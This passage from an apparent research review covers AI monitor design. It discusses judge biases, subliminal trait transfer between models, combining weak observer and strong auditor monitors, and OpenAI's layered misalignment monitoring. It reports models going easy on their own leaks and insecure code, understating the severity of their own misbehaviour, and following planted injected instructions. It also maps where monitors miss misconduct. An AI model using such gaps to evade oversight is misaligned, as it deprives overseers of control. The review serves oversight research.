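Accurate models tend to resemble capable judges, so a high score may be deserved. Controlling for the judged model's accuracy lowered the correlation, but it remained for every judge, ranging from 0.35 to 0.65. Smaller judges tended to show a stronger correlation, with 0.60 for Qwen2.5-7B against 0.42 for the 72B model, and 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8B against 0.45 for the 70B model, but the 9B and 27B Gemma 2 judges both had 0.65.

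Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, by analogy with interviewers who prefer candidates like themselves, but shared blind spots alone could produce the same result. A judge without an answer key will accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself, no matter which model wrote it. The correlation is good evidence that similar models make poor judges of each other, but it does not show that a judge favours answers because a similar model wrote them.

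### When a weak model knows something the strong one doesn't

The same measure helps explain when a weak model can teach a stronger one. Goel and colleagues trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels written by models of 1 to 3 billion, in 12 pairings across 15 language tasks. The larger models improved more on tasks where they were initially less similar to their supervisors. The correlation between initial similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy.

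On average, the students' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, passing the 79.2% scored by their supervisors, which had already trained on the task. The students must have learned some answers from the supervisor, because they got 42% right on a set of questions that the supervisor had answered correctly and a student trained on the true answers had got wrong.

A weaker model can therefore have knowledge that a stronger one lacks, which is encouraging for using weak observers and is also a reason to prefer an observer whose mistakes differ from the target's. However, the experiment tested teaching rather than monitoring.

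Such differences may be shrinking. Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Today's strongest models may have converged further, but the study only covers models from 2025 or earlier.

### Favouring a relative's work

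An experiment can show leniency only if it holds the quality of the work constant. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who Judges Matters* with four open-weight model families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family chose the better of two answers to each of 194 prompts. No judge rated its own text, so any favouritism was towards a relative of a different size.

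Awuni and colleagues tested whether judges favor their own family by comparing different judges' verdicts on the same family's answers. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families would make a judge from the best family look biased even if it were fair. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support, while the other three judges gave them 54.4% on average, a difference of 7.6 points. Every family showed such a difference, from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. Adjusting for human verdicts on a sample of the answers did not reduce the effect.

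Familiar wording may explain much of the judges' preference for text from their own family. They gave such text about twice the probability per token that they gave other text. Controlling for this reduced the family effect by 61%, although this correlation does not prove that familiarity caused the preference. The order of the answers was a bigger problem than family. Swapping the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of cases.

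Other results support the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges ranked eight medical answers, two from each family. They ranked their own family's answers 1.27 places higher than outside judges did. However, one of those two answers was the judge's own, so self-preference could explain the result. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that LLaVA-1.5, a model that processes images as well as text, tended to favour its successors, which had inherited much of its training process. This resembles an older model monitoring a newer one from the same developer.

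*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* found no such favouritism, even when the judge, Qwen2.5-7B, had the same weights as the model that wrote the text. Qwen never did better than the unrelated DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, although DeepSeek's greater capability could have hidden a small preference.

### Self-preference or uncertainty?

Some apparent self-preference is only guesswork. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a judge that got a question wrong may be unable to tell which of two answers is better, and will then often choose its own worse answer by accident. To measure this, they replaced the judge's answer with an equally bad one from another model and asked the judge to choose again. They counted self-preference as how much more the judge favored its own answer than the replacement.

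They repeated four earlier studies in this way, with 16 models and nine datasets, and about half of the original results lost statistical significance. The results for Qwen2.5 judges on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, show the difference:

| Judge's parameters (billions) | Probability of choosing its own worse answer | Extra support compared with another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
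| 0.5 | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| 14 | 24.9% | +9.2 points |
| 32 | 22.3% | +11.9 points |

The smallest judges chose almost at random and would have treated any model's bad answer the same way. The larger judges made fewer mistakes, but more than half of the 32-billion-parameter judge's mistakes came from favouring its own answers. Goel and colleagues found a stronger effect in small judges, but this does not necessarily contradict these results, because they controlled for the accuracy of the judged model and not for the judge's own uncertainty. If a small observer passes bad work from a model in its own family, the company should first check whether it also passes equally bad work from unrelated models. If it does, hiding which model produced the work won't help.

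Being told who wrote a transcript can also bias a monitor. *Section 4b*, a third party's summary of Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, describes a test of whether Claude models rate a transcript more highly when told that Claude wrote it. The stronger Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 did so by less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale. Claude Haiku 4.5, the kind of small model that a developer might use as an observer, showed measurable favouritism. A developer can easily avoid this bias by leaving the target's name out of the transcript.

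### Rating an action in the conversation that produced it

A model may also judge an action more leniently because of where it appears in the conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the same action in different positions. In the baseline, the action appeared in the user's message in a new conversation. In the other versions, it appeared as the model's own output, either earlier in the same reply or in its previous turn.

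The four main datasets covered coding and the use of software tools:

- **Code correctness.** A model writes a fix for a real software problem and rates whether it works.
- **Code risk.** Comments planted in the files lead the model to write insecure code, and it then rates the danger.
- **Computer use.** The model rates actions in 200 prepared situations, such as phishing emails and false virus warnings.
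- **Confidential email.** The model can leak company documents, and it rates the risk of doing so.

Software tests established which code fixes worked. When GPT-5 rated the correctness of its own code in a new conversation, its AUROC was 0.99. This fell to 0.92 when the code was in its previous turn and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in the same turn. GPT-5 had mainly raised its ratings of the code that failed. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code in the same two formats, its AUROC remained 0.99, so the format by itself did not cause the drop.

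The effect could be severe. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve code that had followed the planted instructions. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Letting the model reason for longer did not reliably reduce the bias.

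The bias appeared when the structure of the conversation made the action look like the model's own. Telling a model that it had written the code was not enough. When Khullar and colleagues kept the code in the user's message and changed only the stated author, average ratings usually moved by no more than half a point out of 10.

Monitoring an agent by asking it a follow-up question takes little extra compute, because the model has already processed the conversation. But a developer who tests this monitor on stored transcripts from other models may overestimate it, since it may score 0.99 in the test and 0.89 on its own actions in use. Self-reports can also understate how serious an action was. In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models identified the type of their own misbehaviour reasonably well but rated nearly all of it as low severity, so a system that escalated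 only the serious reports would escalate almost none of it.

### What a fresh context fixes

A smaller sibling with its own conversation should largely escape self-attribution bias, because it did not take the action and receives the transcript as material to review. A separate conversation appears to help even a model with the same weights as the target. *Self attribution bias when AI monitors go easy on themselves*, a blog post about the experiments, includes a reply that compares models' ratings of their own code and of other models' code in new conversations. The models showed little systematic leniency towards their own code.

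The developer still has to format the transcript carefully. In the prepared computer-use situations, models sometimes gave milder ratings to actions in their own turn, even though they had not produced them. The safest choice is to put the whole transcript in a user's message instead of replaying the target's turns as the monitor's own. Monitors built on the target's weights did almost as well on a pasted conversation as on the original. It is less certain whether the observer role trained into Qwen3.6-27B would also give milder ratings. It answers within the assistant's conversation, but Khullar and colleagues did not test a role trained separately for monitoring.

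A new conversation does not give the monitor new knowledge. If the agent wrote the faulty login page because it and the monitor learned an unsafe method from the same examples, the monitor will probably accept that method wherever it appears. But shared training does not guarantee this failure. GPT-5 scored 0.99 on its own code in a new conversation, recognising almost all the failures it had just produced.

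### Traits that pass through training data

Developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, and this can pass on more than skills. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect that they called subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from data that seems to have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

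1. The experimenters instruct a model, the teacher, to love a certain animal, such as cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter removes any reply that contains anything except numbers.
4. A second model, the student, trains on about 10,000 of the remaining replies.
5. The experimenters ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

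The original explanation was that teacher and student began from the same weights. The teacher's preference slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student with the same starting weights can learn to match those numbers by changing in the same direction as the teacher, which also moves it toward the preference. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports part of this account, finding that the internal changes behind a preference fit text from the same model best and carry over less reliably to other models.

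*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested how much the two models need to share. They used small open models, mainly Pythia-160M, for which they could vary the starting weights and the order of the training data separately. They counted a run as transfer if the student was more likely to name the animal than every comparison student trained on neutral numbers was.

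| Teacher and student | Runs with transfer | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo, an unrelated family | 14% | 2.5 |

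The effect therefore doesn't require a common base, but it is far stronger with one when the student learns from numbers. A smaller sibling cannot share the target's starting weights, because its network has a different shape. On this evidence, it would acquire much less from the target than a copy would.

Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models when the student instead learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, a common way to train small models from large ones. Pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage. Pythia-160M passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them. In that series, transfer was therefore weaker from a large teacher to a small student, the combination that matters most for a weak observer.

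Filtering the text does not fully solve the problem either, because the teacher's probabilities can favour an animal's name even when the text never mentions the animal. When Tang and colleagues excluded animal names from the training signal, transfer fell sharply, but some remained when teacher and student were the same model. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that students may also acquire traits related to the teacher's, so testing only for the original trait could miss some of what they learned.

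### When subliminal learning fails

The effect is fragile in many settings. Nief and colleagues trained their students with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. Transfer was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and weak or absent with very small or very large ones, though the best size also depended on the animal. When they trained all of the model's weights instead, transfer disappeared. Tang and colleagues, however, found transfer after training all the weights of Pythia-160M, which is much smaller than the models Nief and colleagues used and had not been trained as a chatbot. Full training may therefore prevent the effect only in some models.

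The student also had to see similar prompts in training and testing for the trait to appear. In one experiment, the Qwen student trained with its standard opening instruction, which says that it is Qwen. When tested with the same instruction, it named wolves in 50.4% of replies, compared with 8.9% before training. When tested with no instruction, it named them in only 12.9%. A developer who tests an observer without its usual prompt could therefore miss a trait that appears in normal use.

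Some models hardly show the effect. Nief and colleagues did not find it in Llama 3.1. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found a larger effect in Qwen than in Gemma and essentially none in Ministral.

These experiments mostly track harmless preferences for animals, trees and colours, and Tang and colleagues warn that other traits may behave differently. The worrying case for oversight is a target that hides its mistakes and an observer that has learned to treat them as acceptable. None of the experiments tests whether a monitor with an inherited trait becomes worse at reporting that trait in other models. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping the target's output and probabilities out of the observer's training, but this rules out an efficient way to make a small model more capable. The developer also has to check whether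 the two models share a teacher, since both could have acquired the same trait from it without learning from each other.

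## How the observer and the auditor are combined

How much two monitors' shared errors matter depends on how the company combines their verdicts. It has three main options:

- **Either-alarm.** Both monitors read every run, and a run goes to a person if at least one of them flags it.
- **Filter.** The observer reads every run and the auditor reads only the runs that the observer flagged. A run goes to a person if both flag it.
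- **Filter with a sample.** The auditor also reads a random sample of the runs that the observer cleared, and anything it flags there goes to a person too.

### The same runs under each arrangement

Suppose the company's coding agent completes 10,000 runs and misbehaves in 50 of them. The observer catches 70% of the bad runs and the auditor catches 90%. Each also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,950 runs, and we assume for now that their mistakes are independent.

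With either-alarm, the pair misses a bad run only if both monitors miss it. The chance of that is 0.3 × 0.1 = 3%, so the pair catches 48.5 of the 50 bad runs on average. Both monitors clear an innocent run 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time. The other 9.75% of innocent runs, about 970, become false alarms.

With the filter, a run counts as flagged only if both monitors flag it. Together they catch 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of the bad runs, or 31.5 runs on average, and raise false alarms on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the innocent ones, or about 25 runs. The observer clears 15 bad runs and roughly 9,450 innocent ones. A 5% sample of all the cleared runs contains about 473 runs, of which 0.75 are bad on average, so auditing the sample catches about 0.7 more bad runs.

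| Arrangement | Bad runs caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true | Runs the auditor reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor alone | 45 | 498 | 8% | 10,000 |
| Either-alarm | 48.5 | 970 | 5% | 10,000 |
| Filter | 31.5 | 25 | 56% | 533 |
| Filter with a 5% sample | 32.2 | 49 | 40% | 1,006 |

Compared with the auditor alone, the either-alarm rule catches 3.5 more bad runs and raises 473 more false alarms, or 135 for each extra catch. The company might do as well by lowering the auditor's threshold, so a fair comparison must hold false alarms constant. If each monitor flagged only 2.5% of innocent runs, the pair would flag 4.9%, about the same as the auditor alone does now. Suppose that at this stricter setting the observer catches 60% of bad runs and the auditor 85%. Together they catch 1 − 0.4 × 0.15 = 94%, or 47 bad runs instead of the 45 the auditor now catches alone, which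 is a real but small gain for a second reading of every run.

With the filter, the auditor misses 13.5 bad runs it would otherwise have caught, but it raises 95% fewer false alarms and has 95% less to read. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools for testing computer security, explains the improvement with likelihood ratios. A monitor's likelihood ratio is its detection rate divided by its false-alarm rate, here 14 for the observer and 18 for the auditor. If their errors are independent, the ratios multiply to 252. The odds that a random run is bad are 1 to 199, so the odds that a run flagged by both monitors is bad are 252 to 199, a probability of 56%.

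The review's own example has a laxer first stage, which flags 90% of real problems and 30% of harmless cases. A second judge then confirms 85% of the real problems and 10% of the harmless cases that reach it. When 5% of all cases are real problems, adding the second judge raises the share of alarms that are correct from 14% to 57% but lowers the share of real problems detected from 90% to 76.5%.

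### The observer's detection rate is a ceiling

In a filter, the auditor never reads a run that the observer cleared, so even a perfect auditor would catch only 35 of the 50 bad runs. Replacing the 90% auditor with a perfect one adds 3.5 catches, while raising the observer's detection rate from 70% to 90% adds 9.

The easiest way to raise that rate is to lower the observer's threshold, since the auditor will remove most of the extra false alarms. Suppose a lower threshold lets the observer catch 90% of bad runs while flagging 20% of innocent ones. The auditor then reads 2,035 runs, and the filter catches 40.5 bad runs with about 100 false alarms. Lowering the threshold works only if the observer ranks most bad runs above most innocent ones.

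In *WebOverlay* (2026), small image models did not rank pages well enough to serve as filters for the main model. The task was to find overlays, such as pop-ups that cover a web page, and the filters were tested on 2,364 pages. Halving the number of pages sent to the main model lost about a third of the true overlays. One small model scored nearly every page close to 0.5, so every threshold either forwarded most pages or lost many overlays. *WebOverlay* recommends running the main model on every page and using a filter only when traffic peaks.

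*Escalate or Close* (2026) had more success with web requests, but the results varied greatly by type of attack. A lightweight first stage passed the most suspicious 20% of traffic to a fast model called Jev. The experimenters then tested the pair on families of attack left out of training. One was path traversal, in which an attacker asks a website for files outside the folders it is meant to share.

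| First stage | Path traversal attacks flagged in the end |
|---|---|
| None (Jev reads everything) | 99% |
| Fixed rules, with no training on attacks | 97% |
| ModernBERT, a small language model | 79% |
| N-gram model, which uses short sequences of text | 19% |

With the fixed rules as the first stage, the pair flagged only 29% of attacks that bypass a login, because the rules gave most of those attacks a suspicion score of zero. The pair flagged 73% of recent real-world exploits, while Jev alone flagged 98%.

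An observer's 70% detection rate could likewise be an average of 95% for familiar misconduct and almost 0% for a new kind. The filter would then miss nearly every run of the new kind, whichever auditor was used. A company should therefore check the observer's detection rate for each type of misconduct it has examples of, and not expect the average to hold for types it has never seen.

### Sending only the doubtful runs

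The filter also loses bad runs that the observer caught and the auditor then cleared, 3.5 of them in the example. Two thresholds can prevent some of these losses. The system clears every run below the lower threshold, raises an alarm for every run above the upper one, and sends only the runs in between to the auditor.

Suppose the observer is almost certain about 20 of the 35 bad runs it flagged and, wrongly, about 10 innocent ones. The system raises alarms for these 30 runs directly. The auditor reads the remaining flagged runs and confirms 13.5 of the 15 bad ones, with 24 false alarms. Together they catch 33.5 bad runs with 34 false alarms, a gain of two catches with about ten more false alarms. The pair still can't catch more than the 35 bad runs the observer flagged.

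In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested such a system at Google DeepMind. They used probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and a prompted Gemini model to judge the uncertain cases. A probe combined with Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, with Flash needed for less than 10% of requests. The error measure gave most weight to false alarms on ordinary requests, and the margins of uncertainty were wide.

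A plain filter cannot detect more than its second stage would alone at the same threshold. The probe could improve on Flash because the system accepted the probe's confident verdicts, and because the probe was already about as accurate as Flash. This is good evidence for pairing a language model with a low-compute monitor that has access to the monitored model's internals, but weaker evidence for using a smaller model of the same family that only reads transcripts. The experiment also covered users' requests rather than an agent's actions.

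### What the random sample is for

The 5% sample is useful for estimating how many bad runs the observer misses. It is a poor way to find bad runs, because it nearly doubles how much the auditor reads and adds less than one catch.

Each missed run has a 5% chance of entering the sample and, once there, a 90% chance of being flagged, so its overall chance of being found is 4.5%. Each one found therefore represents about 22 among the cleared runs. The company can learn little from one batch, because the chance of finding any of the 15 missed runs is only about 50%. After 20 batches of the same size, it should have found 13 or 14, enough for a rough estimate. People also have to check the roughly 24 false alarms in each sample, or the estimate will be far too high.

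The company can find more of the missed runs by sampling risky work more heavily. If 10 of the 15 missed runs were among 1,000 cleared runs in which the agent handled passwords, spending all 473 readings on those 1,000 would catch about four of them. But the company would then learn nothing about the other cleared runs, so some of the sample should stay random.

### When both monitors miss the same runs

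The example has assumed that the two monitors' mistakes are independent, but models often make the same errors, even when they come from different families. If m1 and m2 are the two miss rates and r is the correlation between the misses, the share of bad runs that both monitors miss is:

joint misses = m1 × m2 + r × √(m1 × (1 − m1) × m2 × (1 − m2))

In the example, m1 is 0.3 and m2 is 0.1, so the square root is √(0.21 × 0.09), or about 0.137. With r = 0, 3% of bad runs get past both monitors. With r = 0.5, that rises to 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.137, or about 9.9%. The auditor alone misses 10%, so the observer adds almost nothing. With these miss rates, r cannot go much above 0.5, because the runs that both monitors miss cannot outnumber the runs that the auditor misses.

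A correlation of 0.5 is high but plausible, since Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors. If the misses of an observer and an auditor had a correlation of 0.391, both would miss the same 8.4% of bad runs, and either-alarm would catch 45.8 of the 50 instead of 48.5.

With the false-alarm rates in place of the miss rates, the same formula gives the share of innocent runs that both monitors flag. The next table uses the same value of r for both kinds of error.

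| Correlation | Either-alarm: caught | Either-alarm: false alarms | Filter: caught | Filter: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.5 | 970 | 31.5 | 25 |
| 0.25 | 46.8 | 852 | 33.2 | 143 |
| 0.5 | 45.1 | 734 | 34.9 | 261 |

Under the either-alarm rule, the observer is useful only for the five bad runs that the auditor misses. It catches 3.5 of them on average if its misses are independent of the auditor's, but hardly any if it tends to miss the same runs.

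The filter loses every run that the observer misses, whether or not the auditor would have caught it. Its total is therefore the number of the observer's 35 catches that the auditor confirms. When the auditor's misses are mostly runs that the observer also missed, fewer of them are among those 35, and the filter catches slightly more.

Correlated false alarms are a bigger problem for the filter. Its advantage is that two independent monitors rarely flag the same innocent run. If their false alarms have a correlation of 0.5, they do so ten times as often, and the share of alarms that are true drops from 56% to 12%. Misses and false alarms can have different correlations, so a company should measure both on labelled runs before it chooses an arrangement.

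Shared misses also make the random sample less reliable. At r = 0.5, the auditor catches only 67% of the bad runs that the observer cleared, instead of 90%. A company that assumed 90% would underestimate the observer's misses by about a quarter. People have to read some of the cleared runs to find the bad ones that both monitors miss.

*Agentic Security* argues that two prompts to the same model amount to a single detector with extra delay, so the second stage should differ from the first in some way that matters. It could come from another provider, use another kind of evidence, or be a fixed rule that checks something the first model cannot fake.

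### False alarms when misbehaviour is rare

One bad run in 200 may be far too many for a deployed agent. Ellis (2026) reports in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* that a monitor covered tens of millions of runs by OpenAI's internal coding agents up to March 2026. It raised no alerts of the highest severity and about 1,000 of moderate severity, which is at most about one alert per 10,000 runs.

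Suppose 1,000 runs in 10 million are bad. The auditor from the example, working alone, would catch 900 of them and raise 500,000 false alarms. The filter would catch 630 and still raise about 25,000 false alarms. No team could check that many alarms carefully, so a false-alarm rate of 5%, which METR considered manageable when evaluating a model, is far too high for routine monitoring.

Systems that watch ordinary traffic need a much lower false alarm rate. In its probe experiments, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on filters against dangerous requests, set every classifier to refuse only 0.1% of conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats. At that rate, one monitor would raise 10,000 false alarms in 10 million innocent runs, and two independent monitors in sequence would raise 10. Lowering the false alarm rate also lowers detection, so a detection rate measured at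 5% false alarms doesn't show how much the same monitor would catch at 0.1%.

Hall and Thompson conclude from their rerun of METR's tests that AI auditors are not yet a feasible way to catch nearly every bad run, but are very useful for estimating how common misconduct is. An estimate has to correct for the monitor's errors:

share of bad runs = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

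In the example of 10,000 runs, the auditor alone flags 5.425%. The formula gives (5.425 − 5) / (90 − 5) = 0.5%, which is correct. But if the auditor's true false-alarm rate is 5.5% and the company believes it is 5%, the estimate is 1.1%, more than twice the true figure. If only one run in 10,000 were bad, the same mistake would make the estimate about 60 times too high. Hall and Thompson's conclusion therefore holds best for common misconduct. For rare misconduct, people have to check the alarms before counting them.

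### OpenAI's layered system

According to Ellis, OpenAI's monitor in March 2026 was GPT-5.4 Thinking at its highest reasoning setting. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was deploying activation classifiers alongside automated investigators that work in several stages. Together they were meant to follow the models' reasoning and tool use in real time.

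OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on October 29, sets out the system as a series of layers:

| Layer | What does the work |
|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes |
| 1 | A model that reviews the activity |
| 2 | An agent that investigates |
| 3 | Automated investigation |
| Response | People |

This arrangement resembles the filter but has more stages between the first monitor and the people. GPT-5.4's role in March shows that one of OpenAI's own models watched the others, but OpenAI labels the layers by function rather than by model, so it is unclear which model reviews or investigates now.

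Having so many layers makes sense because misconduct is rare. Suppose four automated layers each pass on 95% of the bad runs they receive and 10% of the innocent ones, independently. Together they would reduce 10 million innocent runs to 1,000 false alarms and keep 81% of the bad runs. If each layer passed on only 80% of the bad runs, just 41% would reach a person. The early layers in a long series therefore have to miss very few bad runs, even if that means raising many false alarms. These rates are invented, and layers built by one developer may well share errors.

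OpenAI has published some of its findings. In September, along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, it released six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour it had observed in its models over the previous six months.

Misses are harder to count. OpenAI said in March that its monitor had flagged every case that employees had reported independently. This is somewhat reassuring, but employees report only what they notice, which may be the misconduct that is easiest to see. The absence of top-severity alerts is also hard to interpret. A monitor that catches 70% of severe cases would raise no alert 30% of the time if there had been one such case, but only about 3% of the time if there had been three. If the monitor cannot detect a certain kind of severe misconduct, the absence of alerts is no evidence about whether it occurred.

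OpenAI now checks the system with recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of live traffic, and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat it. Recorded incidents can measure detection only for known kinds of misconduct. Audits of live traffic, like random samples, can also turn up new kinds. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) report that outside testers found gaps in the version in use on July 21.

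Coverage also limits how many bad runs the filter can catch, because the first layer cannot flag a run it never receives. If the company's observer received only 80% of the agent's runs, the filter would catch about 25 bad runs instead of 31.5.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines monitoring with fixed tests and adversarial audits. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* adds sandboxes, which are closed environments for running models, and safeguards that block actions. A run that every monitor misses may still do no harm if the agent has no access to anything it could damage.

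### Cost

Probes need by far the least computation of any first stage. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a probe reading all 46 layers of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 1 billion parameters needs roughly 2 billion, more than 5,000 times as many. Kramár and colleagues note that checking everything with a model as capable as the target could double the cost of running the target.

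A small language model falls between the two. *Escalate or Close* estimates that putting Jev in front of 10 million web requests a day would cost about $93,000 a year, and a second model, Clef, $614,000. Each request was about 600 tokens long. At Jev's price per token, reading a million-token transcript once would cost about four cents. METR's Hugging Face investigation cost roughly $300 per transcript, but that also paid for repeated analysis with a far stronger model and for work on 1.2 million file fragments the agents left behind.

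Suppose the company's observer costs $1 per run and its auditor $20. The figures below also include 15 minutes for a person to check each alarm.

| Arrangement | Cost of the models | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor alone | $200,000 | 136 |
| Either-alarm | $210,000 | 255 |
| Filter | $20,650 | 14 |
| Filter with a 5% sample | $30,100 | 20 |

If the company already pays an auditor to read everything, including the observer adds little computation but nearly doubles the work for people. The filter costs about a tenth as much as the auditor alone. Whether that saving is worthwhile depends on how much harm is done by the 13.5 extra bad runs the filter lets through.

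### Delay

Delay matters most when a monitor has to approve an action before it takes effect. A filter's average delay is the time of its first stage plus the share of cases it passes on multiplied by the time of the second. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, measured this for three tasks:

| Task | Cases passed on | First stage alone | Both stages, average | Second stage alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
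| Phishing | 7 of 1,000 | 61 ms | 65 ms | 635 ms |
| Agent risk | 21 of 236 | 81 ms | 133 ms | 568 ms |
| Review of Java code | 89 of 251 | 111 ms | 335 ms | 616 ms |

If an agent took 300 actions and had to wait for approval each time, the two-stage system for agent risk would add about 40 seconds in total, compared with almost three minutes for the second stage alone. The slowest cases improved much less, because a case that the first stage sends to the second has to wait for both. With both stages, 95% of cases finished within 638 milliseconds, compared with 729 milliseconds for the second stage alone.

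An agent can delete a file in less than a second, so an auditor that reads the run afterwards cannot prevent the damage. The company could have the observer block a few dangerous kinds of action until the auditor has reviewed them, and have the auditor read everything else later. The auditor can read the random sample last, since that sample is used to measure how well the observer works.

### Should the auditor see the observer's verdict?

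The observer's flag is evidence that a run is bad. In the example, 6.6% of flagged runs are bad, compared with 0.5% of all runs. An auditor that knows about the flag could reasonably be more suspicious, but it risks repeating the observer's verdict instead of reaching its own.

Suppose the auditor copies the observer half the time and judges independently otherwise. In the filter, it then confirms 261 of the observer's 498 false alarms instead of 25. It catches slightly more bad runs, 33 instead of 31.5, but only 11% of the alarms it confirms are true. With either-alarm, the auditor misses more of the bad runs that the observer cleared, so the pair catches 41.75 bad runs, fewer than the 45 the auditor would catch alone.

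*Agentic Security* models copying in a similar way and finds that a second judge's value falls steadily to zero as it copies more. It is uncertain how often a real auditor would copy, but there are reasons to worry. METR's reviewing model often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about, and some of Elasky and colleagues' weak judges repeated a critic's claims without checking them. A strong auditor may be harder to sway than those judges, particularly by a weaker observer.

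Even when the observer's verdict is hidden from the auditor, the company's software can combine the two scores after both monitors have finished, for example by multiplying their likelihood ratios. This is another reason to hide the verdict, because if the auditor has already raised its score in response to the observer's flag, multiplying the ratios counts the flag twice.

In a plain filter, the auditor can infer the observer's verdict from receiving a run. With a 5% random sample, the observer cleared 473 of the auditor's 1,006 runs, so receiving a run reveals little about the verdict if the company mixes these runs in without labels.

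Showing the auditor the observer's evidence is most justified when the transcript is very long. The observer may have flagged which of 3,000 steps looked wrong, or have a probe score that the auditor cannot obtain. The company could have the auditor score the run blind, then show it the observer's evidence and ask for a second score. Keeping both scores preserves the auditor's independent opinion, and the difference between them shows how much the evidence changed it. To test whether such changes are justified, the company can attach false flags to some innocent runs and count how many more of them the auditor reports than it did when blind.

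## Which model is given which role, and why

The company's design uses the weaker model as the internal observer and the stronger one as the external auditor. Other projects assign the roles differently, for different reasons. Two of the arrangements in this table come from training experiments, where the "monitor" is a judge or teacher and does not watch an agent at work.

| Arrangement | Target | Monitor | Monitor's relative strength | Family | What the monitor sees | Stated reason |
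|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Two strong debaters | A judge | Weaker | Same or different | The arguments, and sometimes the source text | The judge stands in for a person |
| Weak-to-strong training | A strong student | A teacher | Weaker | Often the same | The training questions | The teacher stands in for a person |
| Trusted monitoring | A strong agent that may be deceptive | A model that the developer trusts | Weaker | Often the same developer | Actions and outputs | A weaker model is less able to deceive |
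| Small audit agents | An agent that uses tools | Small models and fixed rules | Weaker | Not specified | Signed records of actions | Simple monitors are easier to interpret and harder to manipulate |
| Petri | Any model under test | A judge | The strongest available | Any | The whole test conversation | Weak judges give noisy scores |
| OpenAI's internal monitoring, March 2026 | Coding agents | GPT-5.4 Thinking | About equal | Same developer | Context, actions and reasoning | The strongest models are the best main monitors for now |
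| METR's Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI agents | GPT-5.6 Sol | Equal for some agents, unknown for the rest | Same developer, sometimes the same model | Transcripts with reasoning | People could not read everything in time |

In debate and weak-to-strong experiments, a weak model stands in for a person who has to supervise a more capable system. The experimenters could easily use a stronger judge or teacher, but then they would no longer be studying that kind of supervision. A company that wants to catch misbehaving agents has no such reason to choose a weaker monitor.

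### Weak models in place of people

In 2024, Kenton and other researchers at Google DeepMind had strong models debate in front of weaker judges. They compared this with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. Judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancy. They were also clearly more accurate with debate than when answering alone if the debaters had read an article that the judge could not see, but on other tasks this second comparison gave mixed results.

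The judge in the article questions lacked information that the debaters had, but the company's observer may see more than any outsider. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well such an observer would do.

Weak-to-strong training, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023, turns the weak model into a teacher. It writes example answers, some of them wrong, and a stronger model trains on them. Experimenters measure the result as the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

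gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that scores 65% has recovered a quarter of the gap.

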